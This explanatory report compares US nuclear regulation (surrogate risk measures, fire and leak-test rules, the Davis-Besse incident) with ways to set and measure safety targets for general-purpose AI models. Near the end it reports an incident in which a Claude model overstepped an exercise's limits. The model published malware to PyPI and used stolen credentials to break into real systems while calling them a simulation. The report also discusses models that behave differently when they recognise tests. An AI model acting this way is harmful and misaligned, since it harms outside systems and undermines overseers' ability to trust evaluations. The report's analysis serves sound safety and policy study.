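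Neither objective is easy to apply to a particular plant, because calculating deaths requires analysts to model the accident, the escape of radioactive material, the weather, the evacuation and the people living nearby. The NRC therefore uses surrogate measures, which stand in for deaths and require fewer of these steps. The main one is core damage frequency, the expected yearly rate of accidents in which the reactor core is no longer covered by water and has no prospect of being covered again soon. Another is the frequency of large early releases, in which a large amount of radioactive material escapes before people nearby can evacuate.

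The surrogates fit together as follows for the objective on prompt deaths:

1. Core damage occurs no more than once in 10,000 reactor-years, where one reactor-year is one reactor running for a year.
2. The containment fails in no more than one in ten of those accidents, so a large release occurs no more than once in 100,000 reactor-years.
3. If such a release gives the average person within a mile at most a 1 in 20 chance of prompt death, that person's yearly risk is at most 1 in 2 million, which meets the objective.

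The 1 in 20 is just the value needed for the calculation to give the right result. NRC staff instead used existing risk assessments to estimate how rare large early releases had to be for plants to meet the health objective.

The commission hesitated for years over whether to adopt a benchmark for core damage frequency. A 1983 version of its policy gave a figure of 1 in 10,000 for a large-scale core melt, but the final statement in 1986 left it out. In 1990 the commission accepted the figure as "a very useful subsidiary benchmark" for judging its accident-prevention rules, but told staff not to impose it as a requirement. From 1997 the staff used it to assess changes that operators proposed to their plants. If a plant was above the benchmark, any change its operator proposed would normally have to reduce the frequency or leave it the same.

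The 1986 statement suggested another surrogate, that large releases should occur less than once in a million reactor-years, but did not define "large". The staff spent several years on a definition. They concluded in 1993 that any version would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives it was supposed to represent, and the commission let them stop working on it. A surrogate can therefore change the standard without anyone deciding to change it.

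Surrogates can also leave out harms that are hard to calculate. The health objectives count deaths but not contaminated land, although NRC staff acknowledged in 1997 that Chernobyl had shown contamination could be a major consequence. In 2000 they recommended against a separate goal for it, partly because their tools for predicting it were weak. How well a company runs its plant is another gap. All the commissioners agreed in 1990 that this was vital to safety, but recognised that nobody could quantify it in the same way as the other objectives.

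### Why compliance has to be calculated

The benchmark of 1 in 10,000 is too low to check by counting accidents. If 94 reactors, about the number in the United States, were each exactly at the benchmark, the expected number of core damage events per year would be 94 ÷ 10,000, or 0.0094. That is one event in about 106 years, and there would still be a 37 percent chance of no event in that time.

A decade without core damage is only weak evidence that the reactors are safe enough. The chance of such a decade would be about 91 percent if the fleet met the benchmark, and still 39 percent if every reactor were ten times more dangerous than the benchmark allows. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the average frequency was below 1 in 10,000 a year would take about 30,000 reactor-years without an event, which is roughly 320 years for the fleet or 30,000 years for a single reactor.

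Accidents could disprove the claim much faster. If the fleet met the benchmark, two core damage events within a decade would have a probability of only about 0.4 percent, so they would be strong grounds for doubting the calculations.

The word "calculable" in the white paper's definition is therefore important. A regulator can test a generator a hundred times and count the failures, but it has to calculate core damage frequency using a model that combines many such measurements with assumptions about how failures interact. The commission decided in 1990 that such calculations were still too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. In a later memorandum on revising the policy, the NRC directed staff to state that the safety goals were "goals" and not limits, but the commission never issued the revision.

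In 2023, NRC staff proposed making the health objectives binding for the first time, in a new set of licensing rules called Part 53. The commissioners rejected the idea. White, whose organisation had proposed alternative wording, describes the staff's version as risk-informed but not fully performance-based, because applicants would in effect have had to carry out a detailed probabilistic assessment. A calculable limit on risk is still performance-based under the white paper's definition, but White's complaint is fair as a criticism of how applicants would have had to show they met the limit.

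The final version leaves more to the applicant. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* (2026) explains that applicants now propose their own risk measures and objectives, then show how their design and controls protect the public. The NRC does not treat those objectives as a "real-time requirement". It has published draft guidance, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, on which measures it would accept.

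### When the NRC considers a performance-based rule

The white paper defined a performance-based approach but did not explain when to choose one. The agency addressed that question in the *Revised High-Level Guidelines for Performance-Based Activities* (2000), which it released for comment in May and issued in September.

Staff first use the four attributes to assess whether a performance-based rule is viable. The guidelines expand the attribute about safety margins into three conditions: the margin must be sufficient, there must be time to take corrective action, and the company must be able to detect and correct a decline in its own performance. The last condition concerns the company's competence, so the same target could suit an experienced operator but not one that would fail to notice a problem.

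If the approach is viable, staff consider whether it would improve on the alternatives. They look at its net benefit, its effects on safety, public confidence, efficiency and regulatory burden, and whether it would fit the existing rules and accommodate new technology. Finally, they check that it is consistent with the agency's other principles, including defence in depth. None of the guidelines is mandatory, and staff weigh them together case by case.

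Public comments exposed some weaknesses in the approach. Some commenters objected to using core damage frequency as a performance measure, and others worried that the NRC would depend entirely on companies' own reports. The agency replied that it would have the final say over what to measure and would remain vigilant about the results, but it did not offer a plan for independent measurement. Commenters also named matters that are hard to assess with risk analysis, including management effectiveness and employees' fitness for duty, which covers problems such as drug use. One accepted that a performance-based approach might not suit the fitness-for-duty rule at all.

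According to Kadambi's manual, the best approach will usually combine prescriptive and performance-based elements, with prescriptive ones only where they are necessary. The agency's general guidelines for analysing new rules similarly favour specifying only the result when there is an enforceable, easily quantified standard with an unambiguous link to something that staff can readily measure. In those cases, staff need a good reason to write a highly prescriptive rule instead.

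The NRC decided to apply the 2000 guidelines only to new initiatives, mainly because it lacked the resources to review everything, so many older prescriptive rules stayed in force. It is now attempting a much wider revision. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the agency proposed to remove outdated requirements and use risk-informed approaches more, for both existing plants and new applicants.

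## What happened when nuclear plants were regulated by performance?

Since 2004, US nuclear plants have been able to choose between two fire rules. One specifies the distances and barriers required between safety systems. The other sets criteria for shutting the reactor down safely during a fire and lets the operator show by analysis that its plant meets them. Of all NRC programmes, this is the closest to an experiment with performance-based rules, although each plant chose which rule to follow.

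### A fire rule written in feet and hours

On March 22, 1975, workers at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks where electric cables entered the reactor building. The flame ignited the cables and the seal around them. The fire burned for almost seven hours and affected more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Fire Protection for Nuclear Power Plants*. It showed that a single fire could damage both a safety system and its backup.

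The fire rule in force at the time, from 1971, set broad objectives but gave no guidance or criteria for judging whether a plant met them, according to *Nuclear Safety* (2008), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). In practice, regulators accepted a plant if it met the fire protection industry's general standards and had an acceptable rating from an insurer.

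The NRC replaced this vagueness in 1980 with a prescriptive rule called Appendix R. When two sets of equipment for shutting down the reactor share an area, the operator must do one of three things:

- keep them at least 20 feet apart with nothing combustible in between, and install fire detectors and automatic suppression such as sprinklers;
- separate them with a barrier that can withstand fire for three hours;
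- enclose one set in a barrier that can withstand fire for one hour, and install detectors and automatic suppression.

These requirements did not fit many of the plants. The country's 104 reactors had 80 different designs, and many were already running when the NRC wrote the rule. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2012) reports that the NRC had granted more than 900 exemptions and similar permissions by April 2012. In one case, an operator found that two safety systems were 17½ feet apart instead of 20. The NRC took eight months to approve an exemption, though its own officials said the safety issue might be minor or nonexistent. An exemption could cost a plant tens of thousands of dollars.

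The exemptions seem to have done little harm. In the late 1990s the NRC used risk assessments from 13 reactors to examine 169 exemptions and found only five that might matter for risk. That suggests many of the rule's fixed numbers were stricter than safety required, at least at those plants. The NRC could not extend the result to the other 90 reactors then operating.

Non-compliance was a more serious problem. Many plants relied on fire-resistant wraps around their cables, but tests in the late 1980s and early 1990s showed that many wraps failed before their rated time. *Fire When Not Ready* (Lochbaum, 2015), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, reports that one wrap with a one-hour rating lasted less than ten minutes. Instead of replacing the wraps, many owners planned to let both sets of cables burn and send workers to operate the equipment by hand. One plant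 reportedly relied on nearly 300 such actions that the NRC had not approved. GAO visited another plant where staff had kept watch for fires for more than five years instead of replacing faulty seals.

Compliance with a prescriptive rule can be hard to check. At a 2014 NRC briefing, Lochbaum pointed out that the agency had taken more than 15 years to discover that nearly half of US reactors did not comply with Appendix R. An inspector can easily measure 20 feet of separation, but cannot tell by looking at a cable wrap how long it would last in a fire.

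### The alternative based on analysis

The 2004 option rests on NFPA 805, a standard from the National Fire Protection Association. Under the rule, published in the Federal Register (2004), an operator that switches goes through these steps:

1. It adopts the standard's performance criteria. During a fire, for example, operators must still be able to control the nuclear reaction, keep the core cool and monitor the reactor's condition.
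2. It puts in place a fixed set of basic fire protections. An operator needs the NRC's permission to use performance-based methods for these.
3. It analyses the plant area by area to find the fire hazards and the equipment that the criteria depend on.
4. For each area, it either follows the old prescriptive requirements or uses engineering analysis, such as fire models and probabilistic risk assessment, to show that the criteria are met.
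5. If its approach changes the approved design, it calculates the change in risk and checks that defence in depth and safety margins remain.
6. It monitors the results and adjusts the programme when risk changes.

Even the performance-based option therefore has a prescriptive minimum. It also builds on the earlier rule, Appendix R, whose basic requirements formed the foundation for every US plant's fire risk assessment (Boulden, 2024, *Insights From 44 Years Of NRC Fire Protection Inspections*).

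After switching, an operator can change its fire programme without asking the NRC first if the change adds less than 1 in 10 million to the yearly core damage frequency and less than 1 in 100 million to the frequency of large early releases. A plant with 17½ feet of separation could calculate whether the risk added by the missing 2½ feet was within those limits and, if so, avoid an eight-month exemption process.

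### Who switched, and what they got for it

In 2012, operators of 47 of the 104 reactors were switching or planned to. By January 2024 the NRC had approved 27 programmes, some covering more than one reactor, and expected no more applications.

Cost was the main deterrent to switching. One of the two pilot plants expected to spend $5 million to $10 million and spent $20 million. Operators of all six plants GAO contacted that were not switching cited cost as a reason to stay with the old rule. NRC officials believed that many operators did not know exactly where their important cables ran and had to trace them before they could assess the risk. Tracing the cables was expensive, but not knowing where safety cables run is a safety problem under either rule.

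Operators of all six switching plants in GAO's sample, and five of the nine consultants and academics, thought switching made plants safer. The operators had just invested heavily in the new approach, so their opinion is weak evidence. The physical changes are stronger evidence. At the 2014 briefing, Duke Energy listed detectors that sense overheating cables before there is smoke, cables that can withstand fire for three hours, and a second way to supply water to the seals on the reactor's coolant pumps. It had also reduced the number of actions workers would have to perform by hand in an emergency.

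A speaker from FirstEnergy, another operator, told the same briefing that the new approach cost more to run than Appendix R "without perceived commensurate improvement in safety". The industry mainly complained that the risk assessments overstated the danger from fire and so directed money to the wrong places. NRC officials told GAO that parts of their guidance were conservative, but not overly so. The dispute was hard to settle because analysts had so few serious fires to check their models against. Plants reported 125 fires from 1995 to 2007, but no fire since Browns Ferry had threatened a reactor's ability to shut down safely.

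Having two rules also allowed some plants to comply with neither for years. The NRC did not penalise certain violations while operators prepared to switch, and they prepared slowly. According to Lochbaum, about a third of US reactors still met neither rule in December 2015, including all three at Browns Ferry, 40 years after the fire there.

The risk estimates did not prevent such delays either. When Duke asked for two more years to finish the work at its Oconee plant, the NRC refused in January 2013 because the added risk was at least four times the maximum it could accept. By then Duke had missed the original deadline. Six months later the NRC issued an order that gave Duke until November 2016.

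### Leak tests whose timing depends on past results

Operators periodically pressurise a reactor's containment building and measure how much air escapes. For the most common type of US reactor, the limit is typically 0.1 percent of the air per day. The rule on these tests, Appendix J, took effect in 1973, and the intervals it set between tests were based on "conservative, engineering judgment", according to an NRC history.

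In 1995 the NRC added a performance-based alternative, Option B. The leakage limit is the same, but a plant with good results can test less often. For the test of the whole building, it needs good results on two successive tests, as a member of the NRC's advisory committee later explained. Guidance has since lengthened the maximum interval from 10 years to 15. A longer interval gives a leak more time to go unnoticed. If a leak is equally likely to start at any point between tests, the average delay before discovery is half the interval:

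| Schedule for whole-building tests | Longest usual interval | Average delay in finding a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Original rule: three tests in 10 years | About 3 years 4 months | 1 year 8 months |
| Option B, from 1995 | 10 years | 5 years |
| Option B, later guidance | 15 years | 7 years 6 months |

The NRC accepted the longer delay because its calculations showed an "imperceptible" increase in risk for intervals of up to 20 years, according to the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body. An NRC study estimated that a performance-based method could cut the cost of the more frequent local tests on valves and other openings by about 58 percent without significantly affecting risk.

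Option B is probably the clearest success among these rules. Operators can measure leakage directly against a numerical limit, and a containment building changes slowly enough that its last two test results are a good guide to the next.

### Maintenance goals that the operator sets

Before the 1990s, the NRC specified which equipment had to be in service, how long it could be out of service and how often operators had to test it. Kadambi, Wallace and colleagues point out in *Risk-informed, performance-based safety* that these requirements were meant to promote good performance but did not explicitly require or confirm it. For example, a plant could do every test on schedule and still have an unreliable pump.

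The Maintenance Rule, issued in 1991, requires operators to monitor whether their maintenance works. They set goals for important equipment, track failures and time out of service, and take corrective action when equipment misses its goals. They must also balance reliability against availability. Servicing a backup pump every week might prevent breakdowns, but the pump would be unavailable in an emergency during servicing. Before taking equipment out of service, operators must assess the risk of running the plant without it.

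The NRC classes this rule as performance-based, but it is partly management-based because operators set the goals themselves. The goals must reflect each system's importance to safety, and inspectors can challenge them. Equipment fails often enough that operators learn within a few years whether a goal was realistic.

### Mock attacks

The NRC tests security by staging attacks. At least once every three years, a trained team tries to get past a plant's guards and reach the equipment that saboteurs would have to destroy to damage the reactor core. The guards have to stop them in time. The NRC defines the attackers in advance, including their numbers, weapons, training and possible help from an insider, in a document called the design basis threat, and keeps the details secret.

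Like the break-in test for model weights described earlier, the exercise requires a set result against an assumed attacker and uses no probabilities. Apostolakis, Lui and colleagues (2012) acknowledged in *A Proposed Risk Management Regulatory Framework*, an NRC task force report, that the risk of an attack is difficult to estimate and that the methods for estimating it are not well established. The NRC assumed a stronger attacker after September 11, 2001, so a plant that had passed one exercise could fail the next with the same defences.

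Operators also know roughly when the exercise will happen, so it shows how well the guards can perform when they are prepared, which may be better than they would on an ordinary night. In addition to the exercise, the NRC prescribes a minimum of ten armed responders at each plant, as well as physical barriers, alarms and background checks.

### The Reactor Oversight Process and Davis-Besse

The broadest change was to how the NRC inspects plants. In the 1990s, utilities complained that inspectors demanded more than the rules required, while GAO criticised the agency in 1997 for tolerating declining performance at some plants. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders et al., 2026) describes how Senator Pete Domenici threatened in 1998 to cut the NRC's budget by a third unless it adopted a risk-informed, performance-based approach. The agency replaced its assessments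 with the Reactor Oversight Process in 2000, after trials at eight reactors.

Under this process, operators report a set of performance indicators every quarter and the NRC gives each one a colour. One indicator is unplanned shutdowns, described earlier. Another is water leaking from the reactor's cooling system, measured as a share of the limit in the plant's licence. Up to 50 percent is green, above 50 percent is white and above 100 percent is yellow. The NRC also gives colours to inspectors' findings, and worse colours bring more inspections and stronger intervention. The industry and a former head of nuclear safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists praised the new system.

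In March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle on the reactor vessel lid at Ohio's Davis-Besse plant found a cavity about the size of a football. Acidic cooling water had leaked through the crack for years and eaten through more than six inches of steel. At that spot, only a stainless steel lining about a third of an inch thick still contained the reactor's high-pressure water. If it had burst, the reactor would have started losing its cooling water.

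The plant's performance indicators had been green. It had few unplanned shutdowns, and its recorded leakage was within the limits. The leakage indicator covered only water from sources the operator had identified, so it excluded a leak that nobody had located. No indicator measured the condition of the lid. There were other warning signs, including acid deposits on the lid and rust-coloured particles that kept clogging air filters, but someone had to investigate their source.

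Risk assessment did not catch the problem either. In late 2001, after cracked nozzles had turned up at other plants, NRC staff drafted an order for Davis-Besse to shut down for an inspection by the end of the year. They then let the plant run until February 2002, relying partly on a risk estimate that GAO later judged flawed. The operator had also misled the NRC, and in 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million over its employees' false statements to the agency about earlier inspections.

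The new oversight process does not deserve all the blame, because it was less than two years old and the corrosion had started under the previous system, which also missed it. But Davis-Besse shows a weakness of performance indicators. A margin between green and red is useful only if the indicator responds to the fault, and at Davis-Besse the physical margin had almost disappeared before any indicator changed colour. The NRC's main remedy was a prescriptive order in 2003 that required plants with similar reactors to inspect their vessel lids by specified methods and at specified intervals.

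### Too few accidents to compare the rules

Kadambi and colleagues argue that almost two decades of data show the benefits of the oversight process, because plants' performance measures improved. Those benefits are hard to establish because much of the improvement came before the new process began. US plants ran just over 60 percent of the time in the 1980s and had begun to exceed 90 percent by 2000, according to Longstreth and colleagues. By then, operators had gained experience, and the NRC had tightened training requirements and stationed inspectors at every plant after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

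Severe fires, like core damage, are too rare for accident counts to show which rule is safer. Suppose 45 reactors follow the newer fire rule for ten years, giving 450 reactor-years, and a severe fire would occur on average once in 1,000 reactor-years under the old rule. If the new rule makes no difference, the chance of seeing no severe fire is about 64 percent. If it halves the risk, the chance is about 80 percent. A decade without a severe fire is likely in both cases, so it would be weak evidence about which rule was better.

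The same problem applies to claims that the older rules worked. In ProPublica's *Editor's Note on Our Investigation Into Fire Risks at Nuclear Power Plants*, George Mulley, who investigated fire enforcement for the NRC's inspector general, complained that the agency "takes full credit for the grace of God".

The record is much more informative about frequent events than about severe accidents. It includes hundreds of exemptions, many failed fire wraps, decades of leak tests and several large cost overruns. These show that performance-based rules can save money on well-understood equipment and that assessing a whole plant can reveal hazards that a fixed rule missed, but not how much either kind of rule changes the chance of a severe accident.

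### Why the change was slow

ANS's *RIPB regulations* (2024), an American Nuclear Society article, quotes Rani Franovich, a consultant who had spent 30 years at the NRC, as saying that "not much progress has been made" since the agency's 1999 white paper on performance-based regulation, except in the oversight process. The remark is too harsh for operating plants, given the fire rule and the steadily longer intervals between leak tests, but fairer for the licensing of new reactors.

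One legal obstacle was that the NRC generally cannot impose a new requirement on an existing plant unless the plant needs it for adequate protection or to comply with existing obligations, or unless it would substantially increase safety at a justified cost. In 1998, staff doubted they could show that a risk-informed fire rule met this standard. When considering wider changes that year, they also worried that compulsory new rules would make plants under the old ones look less safe. The NRC therefore made the new approaches voluntary and had to maintain two systems.

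The analysis also cost a lot, and too few people could do it. GAO found only three US universities with accredited degree programmes in fire protection engineering. Operators who had paid for expensive fire assessments and disliked the results became less willing to try the method elsewhere. At the 2014 briefing, the FirstEnergy speaker warned of "executive disillusionment" with risk assessment.

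Habit mattered too. Kadambi, who worked at the NRC for 25 years, said at the same event as Franovich that the staff's first response to a problem was often to prescribe something. Outside events strengthened that tendency. According to Franovich, the September 11 attacks reversed many of the NRC's efficiency gains in security oversight. The 2011 Fukushima accident then took up much of the agency's attention.

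### New licensing rules and a fight over independence

The NRC developed its older licensing rules mainly for water-cooled reactors. In 2019 Congress told it to write a risk-informed, performance-based alternative for any type of reactor. The first proposal for this alternative, called Part 53, borrowed so much from the existing rules that the industry considered it "neither useful nor usable", according to ANS. The final version came out on March 30, 2026. Longstreth and colleagues report that early reviews found significant improvements for the advanced reactors that qualify. No one can yet judge how plants licensed under Part 53 will perform.

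President Trump had meanwhile ordered a much wider overhaul in May 2025. Executive Order 14300 accused the NRC of "throttling nuclear power development" by guarding against very remote risks. It gave the agency 18 months to revise its regulations and called for fixed licensing deadlines, a less burdensome oversight process and staff cuts outside reactor licensing. More than 25 sets of rule changes followed. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a large revision of its licensing, oversight and siting rules. It also proposed a graded approach to radiation doses below the legal limits, replacing the open-ended duty to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable.

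Supporters say that the old rules imposed costs without making anyone safer, and that the NRC is already working faster. Its technical review of a construction permit for TerraPower, a developer of advanced reactors, took 18 months, nine fewer than planned. But the NRC finished that review before Part 53 was ready, so the new rules cannot be the reason it was fast, and a faster review does not show that a reactor is safer.

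Guerra and Khlaaf object to the direction of the changes in a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. They argue that AI companies' demand for electricity is pushing regulators to loosen established safety principles without tested replacements, and warn that political control will distort how the agency weighs costs and benefits.

The administration has tightened its control over the NRC. In June 2025 Trump fired Commissioner Christopher Hanson, who had spoken publicly about the importance of the agency's independence. ProPublica obtained records of a meeting at which an official named Cohen, who later became the Energy Department's chief counsel for nuclear policy, said, "Assume the NRC is going to do whatever we tell the NRC to do."

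Joslin, Rowell and colleagues (2026), in *Nuclear power's new rule book*, think both sides overstate their case. They argue that less independence will not inevitably cause accidents, and that the good record of existing reactors does not prove new designs will be safe under new rules. They are more concerned that the new designs have very little operating experience, whereas conventional risk assessments draw on decades of it from water-cooled reactors. The NRC is starting to receive these designs, whose risk is the hardest to calculate, just as it gives such calculations a larger role in licensing.

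## Can a safety target be stated and measured for a general-purpose model?

A regulator could state a safety target for an AI model in one sentence, but determining whether a model meets it is much harder. The table lists four possible targets, with illustrative wording and numbers, starting with the one closest to the harm.

| Target | Example | What someone has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly probability of catastrophe | Frontier models together have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a year | Every important route to catastrophe and how likely each one is |
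| Added risk from one model | Releasing this model raises that chance by at most 1 in 100,000 | The risk with the model and the risk without it |
| Capability level | The model cannot complete a simulated attack on a company's network | What the model can do when testers try to get the best out of it |
| Safeguard failure rate under attack | At most 1 in 10,000 harmful requests gets through | How often skilled attackers succeed |

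The last two are surrogate measures, like core damage frequency at a reactor. Testers can measure them more easily than risk, but someone then has to show how they relate to the harm.

### Limits on the risk itself

Other industries limit risk directly. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of US aviation, where a failure that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

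They suggest similar limits for AI, which they call risk thresholds. A threshold might be that a model must not raise the probability of a certain amount of damage from cybercrime by more than a set number of percentage points. One advantage is that a company has to commit to a limit before it sees the estimate, so it can't decide afterwards that the result is acceptable. Another is that the same unit, such as expected deaths, can cover both cyberattacks and biological weapons, so a company could avoid spending heavily on the smaller risk.

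The regulator first has to decide what the limit covers. A limit that counts only harm within 12 months of a model's release would miss harm from a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. The regulator also has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and other industries offer little guidance. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the annual probability limits that Koessler and colleagues cite range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. They argue that regulators are the most legitimate bodies to choose the figure, which companies now choose implicitly whenever they release a model.

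A limit on the total probability of an AI catastrophe would be hard to enforce against any one developer, because the total depends on all of them. A limit on the risk that one model adds avoids this problem but needs a baseline. Suppose five developers release equally capable models in the same month. Each model adds considerable risk compared with a world that has none of the five, but very little compared with a world that already has the other four, so all five could pass under the second baseline. Koessler and colleagues warn that if estimates take account of competitors' expected models, each company could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

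Experts have not converged on how bad the harm would be. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on how severe various risks would be if companies and governments took no additional measures. The experts put substantial probability both on catastrophic harm and on the middle of the five-point scale.

Developers have also expressed the risk in words. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) argued that the company's models at the time did not pose "a significant risk" of autonomous actions that would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. One reader might take that to mean less than 1 in 100 and another less than 1 in 100,000.

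Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk estimates are too unreliable to determine whether a model should be released. They recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. This is close to the NRC's risk-informed decision-making, in which the risk estimate is one piece of evidence among several.

### How analysts build a risk estimate

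Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a way to produce the missing numbers:

1. Choose scenarios that represent the wider risk, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that each step of an attack works, and the damage from a success.
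3. Estimate these factors for attackers who do not use AI.
4. Choose indicators of how much a model could help, such as its scores on certain tests.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if a model reached a given score.
6. Combine the experts' ranges by simulation to get a range for the total yearly harm.

Analysts might then be 90 percent confident that expected yearly damage will exceed $1 billion if a model scores above a certain level. This claim is more useful than a statement about "significant" risk because it can be shown to be wrong. If the analysts predict a tenfold rise in damage and later years' figures show no rise, they know to review their risk model.

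*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), by the same group, applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. For ransomware attacks on small companies, nine cybersecurity experts gave two rounds of estimates with a discussion in between. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their estimates spread further apart for more capable AI. The group also used language models as simulated experts for all nine scenarios. The simulated experts' estimates of additional harm were often lower and more confident than those of the human experts.

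The estimated risk rose with the AI of the time in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in the other two. It fell partly because the simulated experts had given narrower ranges than those in the baseline, so the way the group collected estimates could make AI appear to reduce crime. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

### One misuse target, worked through

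A simple example shows how quickly the uncertainty grows. Suppose that people make 100 serious attempts a year to use a model for a catastrophic attack. One percent of the attempts get past the safeguards, and 1 percent of those lead to a successful attack. The expected number of attacks is 100 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01 a year, or one in a century. Now suppose that each of the three figures could be ten times too high or ten times too low:

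| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts a year | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share that get past the safeguards | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| Share of those that succeed | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| Successful attacks a year | 0.00001 | 0.01 | 10 |

The estimated rate ranges from one attack in 100,000 years to ten attacks a year. Almost any legal limit would fall within that range, so a developer's choice of assumptions could determine whether its model passed.

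The extremes require all three figures to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and each figure has a 90 percent chance of being within a factor of ten, the 90 percent range for the answer narrows to between about one attack every 5,400 years and one every two years. Even then, the average across all the possibilities is about 0.19 attacks a year, 19 times the central estimate, because a few possibilities with very high attack rates raise it. A regulator would have to specify whether its limit applied to the central estimate or the average.

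The errors are unlikely to be independent. If a model turns out to be more capable than analysts thought, more people will probably try to misuse it, and more of those who get past the safeguards will succeed. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper based on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that most current risk models assume independence and that the assumption is "rarely justified". Replacing it takes much more information, because any two factors might be related. A risk model with five factors has ten pairs to consider, and one with ten factors has 45.

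Better data would narrow the range, but much of it is hard to get. Attackers rarely publish their failures, and victims may keep quiet to protect their reputations. As attackers make AI part of their ordinary work, researchers will also find it harder to observe how attackers perform without it. Jackson and colleagues expect that controlled studies with recruited participants may be the only way to measure the difference AI makes.

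### Capability levels

A capability threshold sets a level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards, which avoids the need to predict how many people will attack. Companies already use such thresholds but word them differently. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared three developers' approaches to cyber thresholds as of early 2026. OpenAI's threshold applied when a model could automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's applied when a model gave enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Anthropic's framework had no cyber threshold. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

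Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum based on a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run this test on successive models. Under the proposal, a model that completed the whole attack even occasionally would need stronger safeguards. No model released before 2026 had done so, but two models from April 2026 did. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten.

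Ten attempts give only a rough measurement. If a model succeeds twice, the 95 percent range for its true success rate is about 3 to 56 percent. The proposed rule applies when the lower end of this range is above zero, a condition that a single success always meets. False passes are a more serious problem. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time has a 60 percent chance of failing all ten attempts. Testers would need about 60 attempts to bring that chance below 5 percent.

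Results also depend on how much computing power testers use. In this simulation, performance improved by up to 59 percent when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), with no sign of levelling off. Anterola and colleagues would fix the budget at 100 million tokens so that results are comparable. But an attacker could use more, so a model that fails the attack in testing could still complete it with ten times as many tokens.

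Thresholds for biological weapons are less developed. Anterola and colleagues applied the same method to them and found too little evidence to support any number, so lawmakers lack a defensible figure for one of the harms they most want to prevent.

Tests can also stop being informative within months. Murray and colleagues' cyber models, published in December 2025, used a set of hacking exercises called Cybench as one of their two main indicators. By July 2026 the best AI models could solve about 93 percent of it, and Anterola and colleagues rejected it because it was too easy to show differences between them. A law that set a threshold on Cybench would soon have needed amending.

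Even a good test measures only part of the risk. According to Jackson and colleagues, benchmarks are most useful for showing that a capability exists, and they do not measure how likely people are to use it or how much harm would result. When a model fails a task, that is weaker evidence about its abilities than a success, because it might have succeeded with better tools, more computing power or a different prompt.

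### Models that behave differently in tests

Some targets would cover what a model tends to do, such as whether it stays within the limits of its task. These are harder to test because a model may behave differently if it recognises the test. Participants in the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues also raised this concern.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used login details from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. In its written reasoning, it repeatedly described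 the environment as a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was real.

Anthropic had not foreseen misbehaviour this severe from its pre-release tests. It had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. When Anthropic built one, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models were willing to do so about 30 percent of the time, but only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic could not tell how well the 30 percent rate would predict their behaviour in the real world.

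Such a result could understate the risk, because a model that recognises a test might behave unusually well. It could also overstate the risk, because the model might take harmful actions if it treats the test as make-believe. A regulator cannot correct for this with a safety margin unless it knows the direction of the error. Anthropic says that building tests representative of how a model behaves in use is an open research problem.

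Making tests safer can make them less realistic. According to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026), Anthropic has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders, but many models have web access in ordinary use, so its absence could help a model recognise that it is being tested.

### How many attacks a safeguard has to survive

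Of the four targets, a safeguard's failure rate seems easiest to measure. Suppose testers attack a filter *n* times, each attack independently has the same probability *p* of getting through, and none does. The chance of that result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is below 5 percent if *p* is more than about 3/*n*. The testers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/*n*.

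So if none of 300 attacks gets through, testers can claim an attack success rate of at most about 1 percent. To claim at most 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 attacks if none gets through, or about 47,000 if one does. The arithmetic is the same as for the 30,000 reactor-years in the nuclear example, but an AI developer can run 30,000 automated attacks quickly. If each serious attack took a human expert one day, however, 30,000 would take about 120 working years.

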